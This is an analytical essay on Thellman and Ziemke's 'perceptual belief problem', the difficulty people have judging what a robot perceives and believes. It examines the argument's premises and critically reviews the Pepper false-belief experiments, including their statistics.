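# Thellman and Ziemke's perceptual belief problem in social robotics

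## Why people attribute beliefs to robots

The perceptual belief problem is that people struggle to judge what a robot knows or believes about the objects and events around it, because they do not know how it perceives its surroundings. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (*ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, 2021), Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke argue that this difficulty makes social robots hard to explain and interact with. Someone who walks across a robot's path has to guess whether it has detected them, and someone who asks it to fetch a cup has to guess whether it has detected the cup.

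Both authors are cognitive scientists at Linköping University in Sweden. Ziemke has been professor of cognitive systems there since 2016 and heads the Cognition & Interaction Lab, where Thellman wrote his doctoral thesis on social robots as intentional agents. They submitted the article in December 2019, and it was published in 2021. The first evidence bearing on its argument had already appeared in Thellman and Ziemke's *Do You See what I See?* (2020), which reported four experiments on the same idea.

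### Folk psychology and the intentional stance

People attribute beliefs to robots as part of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. If a man opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it again, an observer might suppose that he wanted milk and thought there was some. People also apply this practice to things that aren't human. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers of moving geometric shapes interpreted the movements in terms of human-like actions and intentions.

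People can predict what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe "given its place in the world and its purpose" and what it ought to want on the same basis. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs.

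Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of nature to the thing's material state, as when someone expects a roof heavy with snow to fall in. From the design stance, the observer relies on what the thing was built to do. A person can predict what a clock will show in fifteen minutes without knowing how its springs work, because clocks are built to tell the time.

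Dennett's standard example is a computer that plays chess. In principle an opponent could predict its moves from its circuits or its program, but in practice both are too complicated, and the opponent does better to ask what the best move would be. One can also say that a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has dropped, but this predicts nothing that a plain description of the device would not. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, place the two machines at opposite ends of a scale, with the intentional stance dispensable for the thermostat and practically indispensable for the chess computer. They expect many robots to lie towards the chess computer's end. They also concede that, although many studies show people taking the stance towards robots, hardly any had measured whether it helps people predict what a robot will do.

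The chess example also leaves out the question of what the machine can perceive, which matters a great deal for robots. Both players have the whole board in front of them, so the opponent never has to wonder whether the computer knows where the queen is. A robot in a kitchen may not detect everything around it. To apply Dennett's recipe, a person has to work out what the robot ought to believe given its place in the world. That depends on what its sensors and software can pick up from there, which the person may have no basis for judging.

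### Attributing a belief without believing in a mind

People can take the intentional stance toward a robot without believing that it has a mind. Ziemke and his co-workers illustrate this with Donald Duck. A viewer who watches Donald chase the chipmunks Chip and Dale understands that he is angry and wants his food back, and could predict what he will do next, without believing that Donald exists. Thellman and Ziemke therefore separate four questions that they found conflated in earlier research: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, what kinds of mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing such states helps people predict robots. The perceptual belief problem concerns how people predict and understand robots, and it can arise whether or not robots have minds.

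Some evidence suggests that people resist describing robots in mental terms. In a 2014 study by Fiala and colleagues, respondents could say that a robot had "identified" the location of a box or that it had "known" the location, and they preferred "identified", the wording without a mental state. Thellman and Ziemke reply that such direct questions invite people to judge whether the robot really has a mind. They point to work by Fussell and colleagues in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but could deny that it had a mind when asked outright.

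That answer seems right but limited, and the perceptual belief problem may not depend on it. A person who thinks the robot has "identified" the box and a person who thinks it "knows" where the box is both expect it to reach for the same spot. Both will be wrong in the same way if the robot's camera never picked up the box. Dennett made much the same point about computers in 1971, when he wrote that the choice of word makes no difference to the calculation.

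Researchers still discuss how attributing mental states to robots relates to believing that robots have minds. The philosopher of science Edoardo Datteri (2025) tries to clarify what researchers mean when they separate the two. They tend to treat commitment to a mental state's reality as something extra, possibly a further belief, that may or may not accompany the attribution. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, use Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance to explain why the same people regard social robots as mere artefacts yet interact with them as if they were real agents. On their account, people can take either stance, which would remove the apparent contradiction.

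### Judging a person and a robot in the same kitchen

If people bring folk psychology to robots, they should judge a robot's behaviour much as they judge a person's. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) tested this with 90 university students in Sweden in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. Each student saw eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, each with a one-line description. Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Ellis mopped the floor, lied about having cooked the dinner, made a fantastic cake, burned a cake, got a tip from the guests, broke a glass, was happy to be in the kitchen and was frustrated over cooking. The students used seven-point scales to rate how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and then how plausible each of seven kinds of cause was, including a conscious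 goal, an uncontrollable event and a disposition.

The ratings for the human and the robot were very close. Intentionality averaged 4.14 for the human and 4.16 for the robot. Students rated the human's behaviour as somewhat more controllable (4.61 against 4.08), a small effect. For the causes, 46 of 58 comparisons showed no significant difference by the paper's count, though seven causes and eight behaviours make only 56. Most of the differences concerned goals and dispositions. Students found dispositions less plausible as causes of the robot's behaviour, but this may only reflect the Swedish word used in the questionnaire, which can also mean "personality trait".

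The average intentionality ratings for the human and the robot were nearly identical overall, but students rated the desirable behaviours as more intentional in the human (5.40 against 5.00). The overall averages imply that they rated the undesirable ones as more intentional in the robot (about 3.3 against 2.9). The gap for undesirable behaviours as a whole was not statistically significant, but Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more inclined than humans to do bad things on purpose.

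The students also seemed to agree with one another. On intentionality, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for the human and 0.97 for the robot. However, these figures measure the reliability of the whole group's average rating, which rises with the number of raters. With 43 raters, a value of 0.97 corresponds to less than 0.5 for a single rater, so individual students could still differ a good deal about the robot.

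In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) gave 49 people the same kind of questionnaire, using pictures of cars with or without a driver, and again found similar average ratings. But agreement about intentionality was 0.96 for the cars with drivers and only 0.80 for the driverless ones, which may mean that some people find driverless cars harder to interpret.

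The kitchen study tells us less about beliefs than its headline result suggests. Several of its descriptions already used psychological terms, and a student who reads that Ellis is "frustrated" or "lies" has little room to interpret the robot as a mere device. Belief was not among the seven causes, and no question was about what Ellis could see or hear. Students also did not have to predict what Ellis would do next, so their answers could not be right or wrong. The study supports the view that people readily apply the same concepts to a humanoid robot as to a person, but finding out whether they apply them correctly requires a different kind of test.

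### The false-belief task

Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a person understands that someone else can believe something untrue. In the best-known version, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the participant has to say where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble and still thinks it is where she left it.

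The test works because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble, she would look in the box, and a participant could give that answer just by knowing where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes. When her belief is false, participants who consider it give a different answer from those who consider only where the marble is. Dennett outlined the idea in 1978, in a commentary on a paper about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind (the ability to attribute an individual's behaviour to mental states). The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned it into an experiment with children in 1983.

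In 2019, Thellman and Ziemke proposed using the false-belief task with robots to measure whether the beliefs people ascribe to a particular robot lead them to the right prediction. Ordinary adults already understand that someone else can be mistaken, so the task doesn't need to test that. Suppose that Sally stays in the room, but behind a curtain. Participants know that a person cannot see through thick cloth. If a robot stands there instead, they have to know its perceptual capability, meaning what its sensors and processing allow it to detect, before they can work out what it believes about the marble. An adult who gets the answer wrong has probably misjudged that capability.

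People's predictions of what a robot will do probably reveal the beliefs they attribute to it, but not certainly, because the predictions also rest on the assumption that the robot will act sensibly on what it has detected. Datteri (2026) criticizes research on robots and the intentional stance for concentrating on beliefs and desires and neglecting this assumption of rationality, which is central to Dennett's theory. A participant might believe that the robot saw a marble move and still expect it to point to the wrong place because they have a low opinion of robots. An experimenter therefore has to show first that participants expect the robot to respond properly when nothing blocks its view.

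When researchers collect predictions by asking "Where does the robot think the marble is?", the wording may suggest to participants that the robot thinks. A large meta-analysis of studies with children found that such differences in wording did not significantly affect success in the task. Researchers who worry about wording can record eye movements instead, since people tend to look towards the place where they expect an action to happen. Thellman and Ziemke recorded eye movements in their 2020 experiments.

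### Mental models and explainability

A person's judgment about what the robot behind the curtain can detect is part of their mental model of it, a working idea of how it functions and what it can do. Such a model can be as simple as "it has cameras where its eyes are," and it may be wrong. In a talk on AI and human cognition, Ziemke (2024) observed that people often credit robots and other AI systems with human-like perceptual capacities and need help managing their expectations. Thellman and Ziemke (2021) call for research on when and why people form mistaken or inadequate models of how robots perceive and think.

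The article's subtitle, *Why Explainability Is a Tough Challenge in Social Robotics*, ties this to the larger field of explainability. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system behaves as it does, and engineers and psychologists have tended to mean different things by improving it. One approach is to expose the algorithm. If a hospital delivery robot stops in front of an open door, its software can produce a record of the sensor readings and the decision branch that led it to stop. An engineer needs this record to trace a fault, but a nurse deciding whether to wait or push the robot aside needs a reason, such as that the robot is trying to reach the ward and believes the doorway is blocked.

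Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, think the field has focused too much on algorithms, often guided by researchers' own intuitions about what counts as transparent. They want robots to explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, likewise argues for explanations that a broad audience can understand, but notes that any explanation is an incomplete approximation of how the system reached its decision.

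Research on self-driving cars gives some support to the preference for reasons. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained a vehicle's behavior in 14 traffic scenarios, and more than 350 others rated the explanations. The raters preferred explanations that cited a purpose to those that said what would have happened under other circumstances, whether they thought a person or a computer was driving. However, the ratings measured quality and trustworthiness, not understanding, and a purpose is only half of a reason. The nurse can easily grasp that the robot wants to get to the ward, but to understand why it stops at a door she can see is open, she also has to grasp what it has perceived there.

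## The argument and its premises

The nurse at the door doesn't know the delivery robot's perceptual beliefs. Thellman and Ziemke define these as "what robots know or believe about the environment based on their perception". These beliefs about surrounding objects and events come from the robot's sensors rather than, say, a floor plan that an engineer loaded in advance. They can be false or out of date. If a robot detects a cup on a table and someone moves the cup while the robot is facing the other way, the robot will still believe the cup is on the table.

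A robot's perceptual beliefs depend on its perceptual capability, but the two are different. Two robots of the same model can detect the same things, yet if one faces the door and the other faces the wall, only the first will know that somebody has come in. An observer can therefore misjudge what a robot believes by overlooking which way it was facing, as she might with a person, or by being wrong about what its sensors can detect. The perceptual belief problem is mainly about the second kind of error.

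Predicting what a robot will do requires knowing what it has perceived as well as what its goal is. A pedestrian may know that an approaching self-driving car is meant to avoid hitting people. She assumes it has detected her and steps out expecting it to brake, but its sensors haven't detected her and it drives on. Thellman and Ziemke make the same connection for robots in general: someone who believes that a robot knows they are in its path will expect it to avoid them.

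Perceptual beliefs also differ from second-order beliefs, which are about another agent's mental state. Thellman and de Graaf use the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper's belief that a ball is under the red cup would be first-order, because it is about the physical world, whereas a belief that the person who moved the ball was trying to deceive it would be second-order. The perceptual belief problem concerns only what robots believe about their physical surroundings, although an observer who tries to work out what a robot believes is forming a second-order belief.

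### The argument in four steps

Thellman and Ziemke's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People predict and explain what robots do by attributing beliefs and desires to them.
2. When a person and a robot share a space, these attributions are useful only if the person can tell what the robot has perceived there.
3. Most people don't understand how robots perceive, and a robot's appearance doesn't reveal it.
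4. So people's attributions are unreliable, and they have trouble communicating and coordinating with robots.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone who knows nothing about cameras may still judge a robot correctly by assuming that it sees and hears what a human in its place would (the anthropocentric assumption). This assumption gives the right answer as long as the robot detects what a human would notice. The argument therefore shows only that attributions are unreliable where human and robot perception differ, and how often they differ depends on the robot and the task.

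In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from an earlier study of theirs. A robot is tidying the middle of a table when a person at one end asks, "Can you pass the cup?", meaning a cup at the far end. The robot has been too busy to look around, so it has no record of the cup. The participants assumed that the robot could see the cup and expected it to hand the cup over.

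Rough geometry shows how easily this can happen. Wang and colleagues put a typical robot's field of view, the angle its camera covers without turning, at less than 60 degrees, compared with more than 180 for a human. Pepper's is 54.4 degrees. At a distance of one metre, that covers a strip 2 × tan 27.2° ≈ 1.03 metres wide, or about 51 centimetres on either side of the centre. If the cup is one metre ahead of Pepper and 70 centimetres to the side, it is 35 degrees off centre, about 8 degrees outside Pepper's view. A human standing in Pepper's place would notice it without turning their head. If the cup were 20 centimetres closer to the middle, Pepper would have it in view and the person's assumption would be correct, but the robot would look the same in both cases.

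Pepper could turn its head to look for the cup, but Wang and colleagues point out that if a robot scans the wrong side first, the person will wonder why it is looking away from the cup and may want an explanation for that too. Someone who knew how narrow Pepper's view was could have told it at the start where the cup was.

### Significant, difficult and unique

In the 2021 article, Thellman and Ziemke describe the problem as significant, difficult and unique in social robotics. They call it significant because a range of things go wrong when people can't judge what a robot knows. People can have trouble talking about objects, as with the cup, or adapting to events, as with the pedestrian. Communication from robot to person can also fail. Thellman and de Graaf note that a robot explaining itself has to refer to objects and events in terms that let people identify them, even though it perceives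 them differently.

In their 2020 paper, Thellman and Ziemke also expected the problem to grow as engineers give robots senses less like ours. Such senses can help robots get around but may make them harder to interpret. How much the problem matters depends on how often these misunderstandings happen and how serious their consequences are. A misunderstanding that wastes a few seconds over a cup would hardly justify a research programme, but one involving a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian might.

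Thellman and Ziemke argue that the problem is difficult because robots' capabilities are diverse and people usually can't infer them from appearance. People therefore don't know when to expect a robot to differ from a human, or in what respect. Expecting less of robots doesn't solve this, because a robot's abilities may exceed a human's or fall short of them. One robot might see through a curtain that is opaque to humans, and another might fail to locate an object by sound when any human could.

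One might object that designers can make a robot's appearance informative. Wang and colleagues propose deepening Pepper's eye sockets until their edges visibly limit its view to 54.4 degrees, and tested this along with other indicators. If that works, the premise about appearance is true only of current robots. Thellman and Ziemke could accept this, since they are looking for remedies themselves. An eye socket can show how wide the robot's view is, but people also need to know things it can't show, such as whether the robot's software recognises a cup.

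The claim that the problem is unique is much harder to defend. It is most plausible when social robots are compared with AI systems that have no body. A woman who wants to know why a program turned down her loan application doesn't need to know what it can see, because she and the program don't share a room. But self-driving cars, which few people would call social robots, also raise the problem, because they share the road with pedestrians. Animals raise it too, since a dog can smell things that its owner can't. So do people with impaired senses. Someone with tunnel vision may look like anyone else but miss the cup for much the same reason Pepper does.

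Unlike robots, dogs all have roughly similar senses, so what an owner learns from one dog carries over to the next. Two robots that look identical may have different cameras, and a software update can change what either of them recognises. The person with tunnel vision can usually work out that the speaker thinks she can see the cup, and ask where it is. A robot that could do this would be no worse off than she is, but many can't.

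Blind people often carry a white cane, which lets others know what to expect. Thellman and Ziemke call one group of possible remedies for robots "white-cane solutions", which suggests that they see the parallel with human impairment. It seems fairer to describe the problem as unusually severe in robots than as unique to them. This change barely affects the argument, because none of its premises depends on the problem being unique to robots.

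### Does prediction depend on beliefs?

Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that beliefs and desires yield no predictions by themselves. Suppose a robotic vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on. Its owner thinks that the robot wants to recharge and that it believes the docking station is in the kitchen. She can't conclude anything about where it will go until she adds a rule connecting its beliefs and desires to its behaviour.

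Her rule for predicting what the robot will do might be Dennett's, that it will do whatever is most rational. Her rule might instead be purely mechanical, for example that the robot turns towards a room if it wants to recharge and believes the station is there. She might even expect the robot to behave irrationally. Dennett declined to define rationality, so two people who follow his rule and attribute the same beliefs to the robot could still make different predictions.

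Datteri is right that it is incomplete to say people predict robots by attributing beliefs and desires. But a person still has to know what the robot believes to apply any of these rules. Even with the mechanical rule, the owner has to know which room the robot thinks the station is in. If someone moved the station this morning, she also has to know whether the robot has detected the change. Datteri has identified another way for predictions to go wrong, but they can still go wrong because people misjudge what the robot believes, which is Thellman and Ziemke's concern.

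A more radical objection is that people might predict a robot's behaviour without attributing beliefs to it at all. Datteri discusses one such method, which the psychologist John Anderson calls "rational analysis". The observer specifies the system's goal, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about the limits of its computing power, and derives the behaviour that would best achieve the goal under those conditions. The observer doesn't have to assume that the system has any mental states.

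Even so, she would still have to know what the robot can perceive. On Anderson's method, the model of the environment should contain the features accessible to the system, rather than those the observer happens to see. She would therefore have to leave the cup out of her model, which requires knowing that Pepper's camera doesn't reach it. So the premise about beliefs and desires may be stronger than Thellman and Ziemke need. Anyone who wants to predict how a robot will respond to its surroundings has to know which parts it can detect, whether or not they think of this as a belief.

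People can sometimes predict a robot's behavior without this knowledge. An owner who has watched her robot vacuum cleaner turn at the same rug every morning can predict, without thinking about its sensors, that it will turn there again. This works until someone moves the rug, and it doesn't help on a first encounter, when Thellman and Ziemke expect the most trouble.

People can also act cautiously when they don't know what a robot perceives. A pedestrian can assume that no car has seen her, and someone who wants a cup can always say where it is. Caution is probably the right policy on a busy road, but a nurse who waited for every robot to pass in a hospital corridor would lose a lot of time, much of it to robots that had already detected her and would have stopped. The premise that useful attributions require knowing what a robot perceives is therefore too strong if "useful" means only "safe".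 It is more convincing for cooperation, where people want to do more than stay out of the way.

### Where perception ends and inference begins

Philosophers have used "perceptual belief" for a special class of beliefs that come from perception and support the rest of what we know. Helton and Nanay (2023), in *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, argue that every way of separating these from other beliefs has problems. One proposal is that a perceptual belief is about the same object as the perception it comes from. But on a common view we hear sounds, while the beliefs we form when we hear a train are mostly about the train.

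Helton and Nanay object to another proposal, that perceptual beliefs don't rely on other beliefs for their justification. They argue that someone who sees a cat behind a picket fence fills in the hidden parts partly from what they know about cats. A belief also isn't perceptual just because perception caused it. An adult's belief that she saw a squirrel when she was four was originally caused by perception, but it is a standard example of a non-perceptual belief.

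Robots raise the same difficulty. Suppose a robot's camera picks up a handle sticking out from behind a cereal box, and its software identifies a cup. One could call this perception or inference. The person who wants the cup doesn't need to decide which it is, because she only needs to know whether the robot has registered the cup.

Helton and Nanay argue against a theory of knowledge in which perceptual beliefs have the special role of linking perception to everything else we are justified in believing. Thellman and Ziemke don't give perceptual beliefs that role. Helton and Nanay also allow that beliefs can be more or less perceptual, and a difference of degree seems to be enough for Thellman and Ziemke's problem. The problem should be worst for beliefs that depend heavily on a robot's sensors. It should be milder for beliefs that come from a floor plan or from something a person told the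 robot, because people can check those without understanding its camera.

The blurred line between perception and cognition makes the problem less self-contained than its name suggests. A person could know exactly how wide Pepper's field of view is and still be wrong about whether it can recognise a half-hidden cup. Thellman and Ziemke seem to have both in mind, since the research they called for in 2021 covers robots' "perceptual and cognitive mechanisms".

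### Do robots really have beliefs?

Thellman and Ziemke try to avoid the question of whether robots really have beliefs. They think people can attribute beliefs to a robot as they do to Donald Duck, without taking those beliefs to be real. In 2019 they wrote that they knew of no evidence that people's views on this question affect their ability to predict what robots do.

In 2025, Datteri questioned whether people can attribute a belief to a robot while staying neutral about whether the robot really has it. Attribution can't just be a matter of what people say, because they can attribute beliefs silently, and they can say "the robot thinks it's an apple" without meaning it literally. Datteri instead defines attributing a belief to a robot as believing that the robot has it, which rules out staying neutral.

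This could be awkward for the argument, because most people seem to deny that today's robots have minds. In the pilot study *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (2026), Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, including Datteri and Ziemke, surveyed 66 people in Swedish. Of these, 47 (71.2%) chose the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 16 (24.2%) said they didn't know, and 3 (4.5%) chose the statement that today's robots have them.

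They were more open to the idea that robots could in principle have thoughts and intentions, with 12 agreeing, 20 unsure and 34 disagreeing. When the researchers asked this again after a series of questions about the nature of thinking, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer. If these answers reflect what people believe, and if Datteri's definition is correct, then 63 of the 66 don't attribute thoughts or intentions to today's robots. The premise that people predict robots by attributing beliefs and desires would then be false of nearly everyone in the sample.

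Datteri's account of the alternatives suggests a solution. An engineer might say that a robot believes something is an apple and mean only that its object detector has produced the output "apple". Other people might use the belief to predict what the robot will do without thinking the robot really has it, as one can accept a premise for the sake of a proof without believing it. Datteri wouldn't call either of these attribution. But both the engineer and these other people, like the person who thinks the robot has merely "identified" the box, will predict wrongly if they misjudge what the robot has detected.

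The exception is someone playing make-believe, such as a man who invents a story with a child in which the robot is their friend. He can decide what the robot believes in the story, but he can't expect the real robot to act on those beliefs. So Thellman and Ziemke can accept Datteri's definition if they widen their premise to include people who merely accept, for the purpose of prediction, that a robot has beliefs.

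People's views about robot minds may still affect their predictions. Someone convinced that robots only follow programs might expect less of a robot's senses, or might expect the robot to miss nothing. Datteri points out that a lack of evidence on this is a good reason to look for some. The survey used a small convenience sample, and having "thoughts and intentions" may sound more demanding than knowing where a cup is. The survey also didn't ask anyone to predict a robot's behaviour, so it can't show whether the 47 people who denied that robots have genuine thoughts would have made different predictions from the 3 who thought they do.

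## What the experiments show

For their 2020 version of the false-belief task, Thellman and Ziemke showed 155 participants videos of the robot Pepper facing two baskets. An experimenter puts a ball in one basket, draws a curtain in front of the robot and silently moves the ball to the other. Someone then asks Pepper where the ball is, and it points to a basket.

An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at either of Pepper's arms before it moved. From where they sat, the ball started on the left and ended on the right. A glance at the left arm implied that they thought Pepper had missed the ball's move, and a glance at the right arm implied that they thought Pepper knew about it.

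Participants seemed to expect Pepper to answer sensibly when nothing blocked its view. In a familiarisation trial before the first experiment, 20 of the 22 recorded glances went to the correct arm.

### Two kinds of curtain

In Experiment 1, 30 participants saw the experimenter draw an opaque blackout curtain, and another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. With the opaque curtain, 11 of 13 recorded glances went to the left arm, so most of the participants who glanced seem to have assumed that Pepper couldn't see the move. A split this uneven would be unlikely if people glanced at random (p = .022). With the transparent curtain, 4 of 10 glances went to the left arm, which is not significantly different from chance (p = .754).

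Thellman and Ziemke take the opaque result as a sign that robots with non-human vision are harder to predict. If Pepper could have seen through the curtain, most participants would have been wrong. But the Pepper in the videos had no working vision, so no prediction was right or wrong. For a robot with ordinary cameras, 11 of the 13 glances would have been correct. The opaque result therefore shows a difficulty only for robots whose senses differ from ours.

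The result is also weak evidence for the anthropocentric assumption. Participants may have reasoned that Pepper couldn't see through the curtain because a person couldn't, but anyone who knew that ordinary cameras can't see through thick cloth would have glanced at the same arm without comparing Pepper to a person.

The transparent-curtain result supports the perceptual belief problem more directly. If people are split evenly, about half of them will be wrong whether or not the robot can see through the curtain. But an even split suggests uncertainty more than an anthropocentric assumption, which would have sent most glances to the right arm. Ten glances are also too few to establish an even split, since they are compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of people expecting Pepper to miss the move. The type of curtain did seem to matter, since Fisher's exact test on the two sets of glances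 gives p ≈ .04.

None of the four experiments put a person behind the shower curtain for comparison with Pepper. Some of the uncertainty about whether Pepper could see through it might therefore come from the video, since participants may have been unsure how clear the curtain looked from the other side. If nearly everyone expected a person to see through it, the uncertainty about Pepper would clearly be due to its being a robot.

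### The noisy containers

Experiment 2 tested whether people would think Pepper had a more advanced human ability. Another 30 participants watched a version with the opaque curtain and two containers that made distinctive sounds when the experimenter opened them or dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain could have worked out from the sounds where the ball had gone. To do the same, Pepper would have had to hear the sounds, connect them with the containers and realise that they were relevant to the question.

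All eight recorded glances went to the same arm (p = .008), but it is unclear which one. Thellman and Ziemke report that the glances went to the left arm and conclude that participants thought Pepper had heard the ball move. But in their design, the left arm points to where the ball was before the move, so a glance at it should mean that the participant thought Pepper had not heard the move.

The simplest explanation is that "left" is a slip for "right", since the rest of their discussion takes the result to show that people thought Pepper could hear. But Experiment 4, in which 33 people watched the opaque, transparent and noisy videos without any information about the robot, gives some reason to doubt this. Their predictions counted as correct if they fitted a robot that could see through the opaque curtain but couldn't see through the transparent one or locate the ball by sound.

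If these 33 people had the same expectations as the participants in Experiments 1 and 2, about 15% of their glances would be correct in the opaque trial and 40% in the transparent trial. In the noisy trial, none would be correct if everyone expected Pepper to hear the ball, and all would be if nobody did. The average over the three trials would therefore be between about 18% and 52%. The actual figure was 44%.

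This calculation is inconclusive because the numbers are small and these participants saw the noisy video after the other two. A recount of the original data, which Thellman and Ziemke deposited online in October 2020, should settle the matter.

If participants thought Pepper could hear the ball move, they credited it with a fairly sophisticated human ability, which would be the study's best evidence that anthropocentric assumptions are strong. If they looked left, they expected Pepper to do worse than a person would, or perhaps hadn't understood the significance of the sounds themselves. Until someone resolves the conflict, it seems best not to count Experiment 2 as evidence for either view.

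### Learning by watching

The participants from Experiment 1 continued watching trials, for a total of five, which Thellman and Ziemke analysed as Experiment 3. Those in the opaque group saw Pepper point to the ball every time, as if it could see through the curtain. Those in the transparent group saw it point to the wrong basket every time. Across both groups, 26% of predictions were correct in the first trial, followed by 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% in the next four.

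They conclude that people can gradually "tune in" to a robot's unusual senses. The five trials show a significant upward trend (p = .003), but nearly all the improvement came after participants had seen Pepper respond once. The last four trials alone show no significant trend on the same test (p ≈ .7), so the improvement looks more like a quick correction than gradual learning. The test also treats every glance as coming from a different person, although the same people watched all five trials, so the reported p-value may be misleading.

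It isn't clear what participants learned. Someone in the opaque group might have concluded that Pepper could see through the curtain, but the rule that Pepper points to the ball would have worked just as well. In the transparent group, the rule that it points to the empty basket would have worked. Because the ball moved from left to right in one trial and from right to left in the next, Pepper also had to switch arms each time. A participant who noticed only this could have predicted every later response without thinking about the ball.

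Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding a trial at the end in which the transparent curtain stays open while the experimenter moves the ball. Participants who had learned that the curtain blocked Pepper's view would expect Pepper to point to the ball, while those who had learned that Pepper picks the empty basket would expect it to be wrong again. For the opaque group, the experimenter could turn Pepper to face the wall. On its own, Experiment 3 shows that people can learn to predict a robot in a repeated situation, but not that they come to understand its senses.

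Pepper was also perfectly consistent, which may have made its behaviour unusually easy to learn. In *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied when people connect what a robot does with what it perceives. Participants sorted squares by colour while a robot on a screen tilted its camera head towards a square and reached for it. The researchers measured whether participants responded faster when the square's position from the robot's viewpoint matched the side of the correct key, a sign that they were taking the robot's perspective.

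Hu and colleagues found that the connection was lost if the robot reached before looking or more than 600 milliseconds afterwards. Its actions also had to match its perception more than 90% of the time. Their experiments measured perspective-taking, not whether people could work out what a robot knows. Still, a robot that recognises a cup only 80% of the time may be much harder to understand than the Pepper in the videos.

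### Telling people what the robot can perceive

Watching a robot takes time, so in Experiment 4 Thellman and Ziemke tested whether telling people about its senses helps. Before each video, 32 participants read a short message on the screen. Before the opaque trial, they read that the robot could see through things that are opaque to humans; before the transparent trial, that it couldn't see through things that are transparent to humans; and before the noisy trial, that it could neither locate objects by sound nor see through opaque things. The 33 people in the comparison group read no messages.

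With the messages, 24 of 38 predictions (63%) were correct, compared with 16 of 36 (44%) without them. The difference was not significant (p = .106). Thellman and Ziemke report an effect size of φ = .32, where 0 means no association, but these counts give about .19. The p-value matches the counts, so the error seems to be in the effect size.

They conclude that verbal information "might not necessarily be helpful", but they did not show that it doesn't help. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 41. They would have needed about 107 glances in each group, roughly three times as many as they recorded, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 19 points.

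In the opaque trial alone, the message raised correct predictions by 42 percentage points (p = .020). This result calls for some caution, because it narrowly misses the stricter threshold of .017 often used when testing three trials separately. But participants also had the most to learn in this trial, since Experiment 1 suggests that few people would otherwise guess that a robot can see through a blackout curtain. In the noisy trial, if people already expected Pepper not to hear the ball, a message telling them so could have done little to improve their predictions.

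The order of the trials may also have weakened the later messages. The opaque trial always came first, and all three videos showed the same model of robot. A participant who thought it was the same robot each time would have read first that it could see through opaque things and later that it couldn't, and might understandably have stopped trusting the messages.

Other research suggests that people do use information about a machine's abilities. In *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (2023), participants followed spoken instructions that could be understood from either their own viewpoint or their partner's. They relied more on their own viewpoint when their computer partner looked modern and capable than when it looked outdated. Perhaps they expected the more capable computer to adapt to them.

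But knowing a system's limits doesn't guarantee that people will act on that knowledge. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and Tivesten of Volvo Cars report that 21 of 76 drivers on a test track crashed while looking at the car or bag in their way, even though they had been explicitly told the driving system's limitations. This shows that instructions can fail, but not that these drivers would have done as well without them. The same is true of Experiment 4, where people still got 14 of the 38 predictions wrong after reading the message.

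### How much the glances can show

The eye tracker detected an anticipatory glance in only about 38% of test trials. Thellman and Ziemke had calculated that 30 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but they had assumed that each would make such a glance. They acknowledge that the null result with the transparent curtain could be due to the small sample.

The missing glances could also bias the results. People who are confident about what Pepper will do may look at an arm early, while those who aren't sure may wait. The recorded glances would then make participants seem more certain than they were. With the opaque curtain, 17 of the 30 participants gave no usable glance, and they might have been divided about what Pepper could see. Asking everyone to choose a basket as well would have avoided the problem.

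More generally, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy note in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* that a growing number of failed replications have cast doubt on the reliability of anticipatory looking and similar measures. I don't think this undermines the opaque result entirely, because participants looked towards the empty basket, which they had little reason to do unless they were considering what Pepper had missed. But these doubts are another reason to want a replication with more people.

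### From Pepper to other robots

All four experiments used videos of one model of robot and participants whose average age was about 25. Thellman and Ziemke say they don't know whether the results extend to all robots, all people and real encounters, but they think the results largely generalise. They rely mainly on a meta-analysis of false-belief research, which found that it made little difference whether the character was a puppet, a picture, a person on video or a person in the room. They add that the ability to infer beliefs is stable in adulthood, except in people with some clinical conditions.

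The meta-analysis suggests that people can infer the beliefs of many kinds of characters, but it doesn't show that they make the same assumptions about every robot's senses. The perceptual belief problem concerns those assumptions. A child who hears a story about a doll has no particular reason to wonder whether the doll can see through a curtain.

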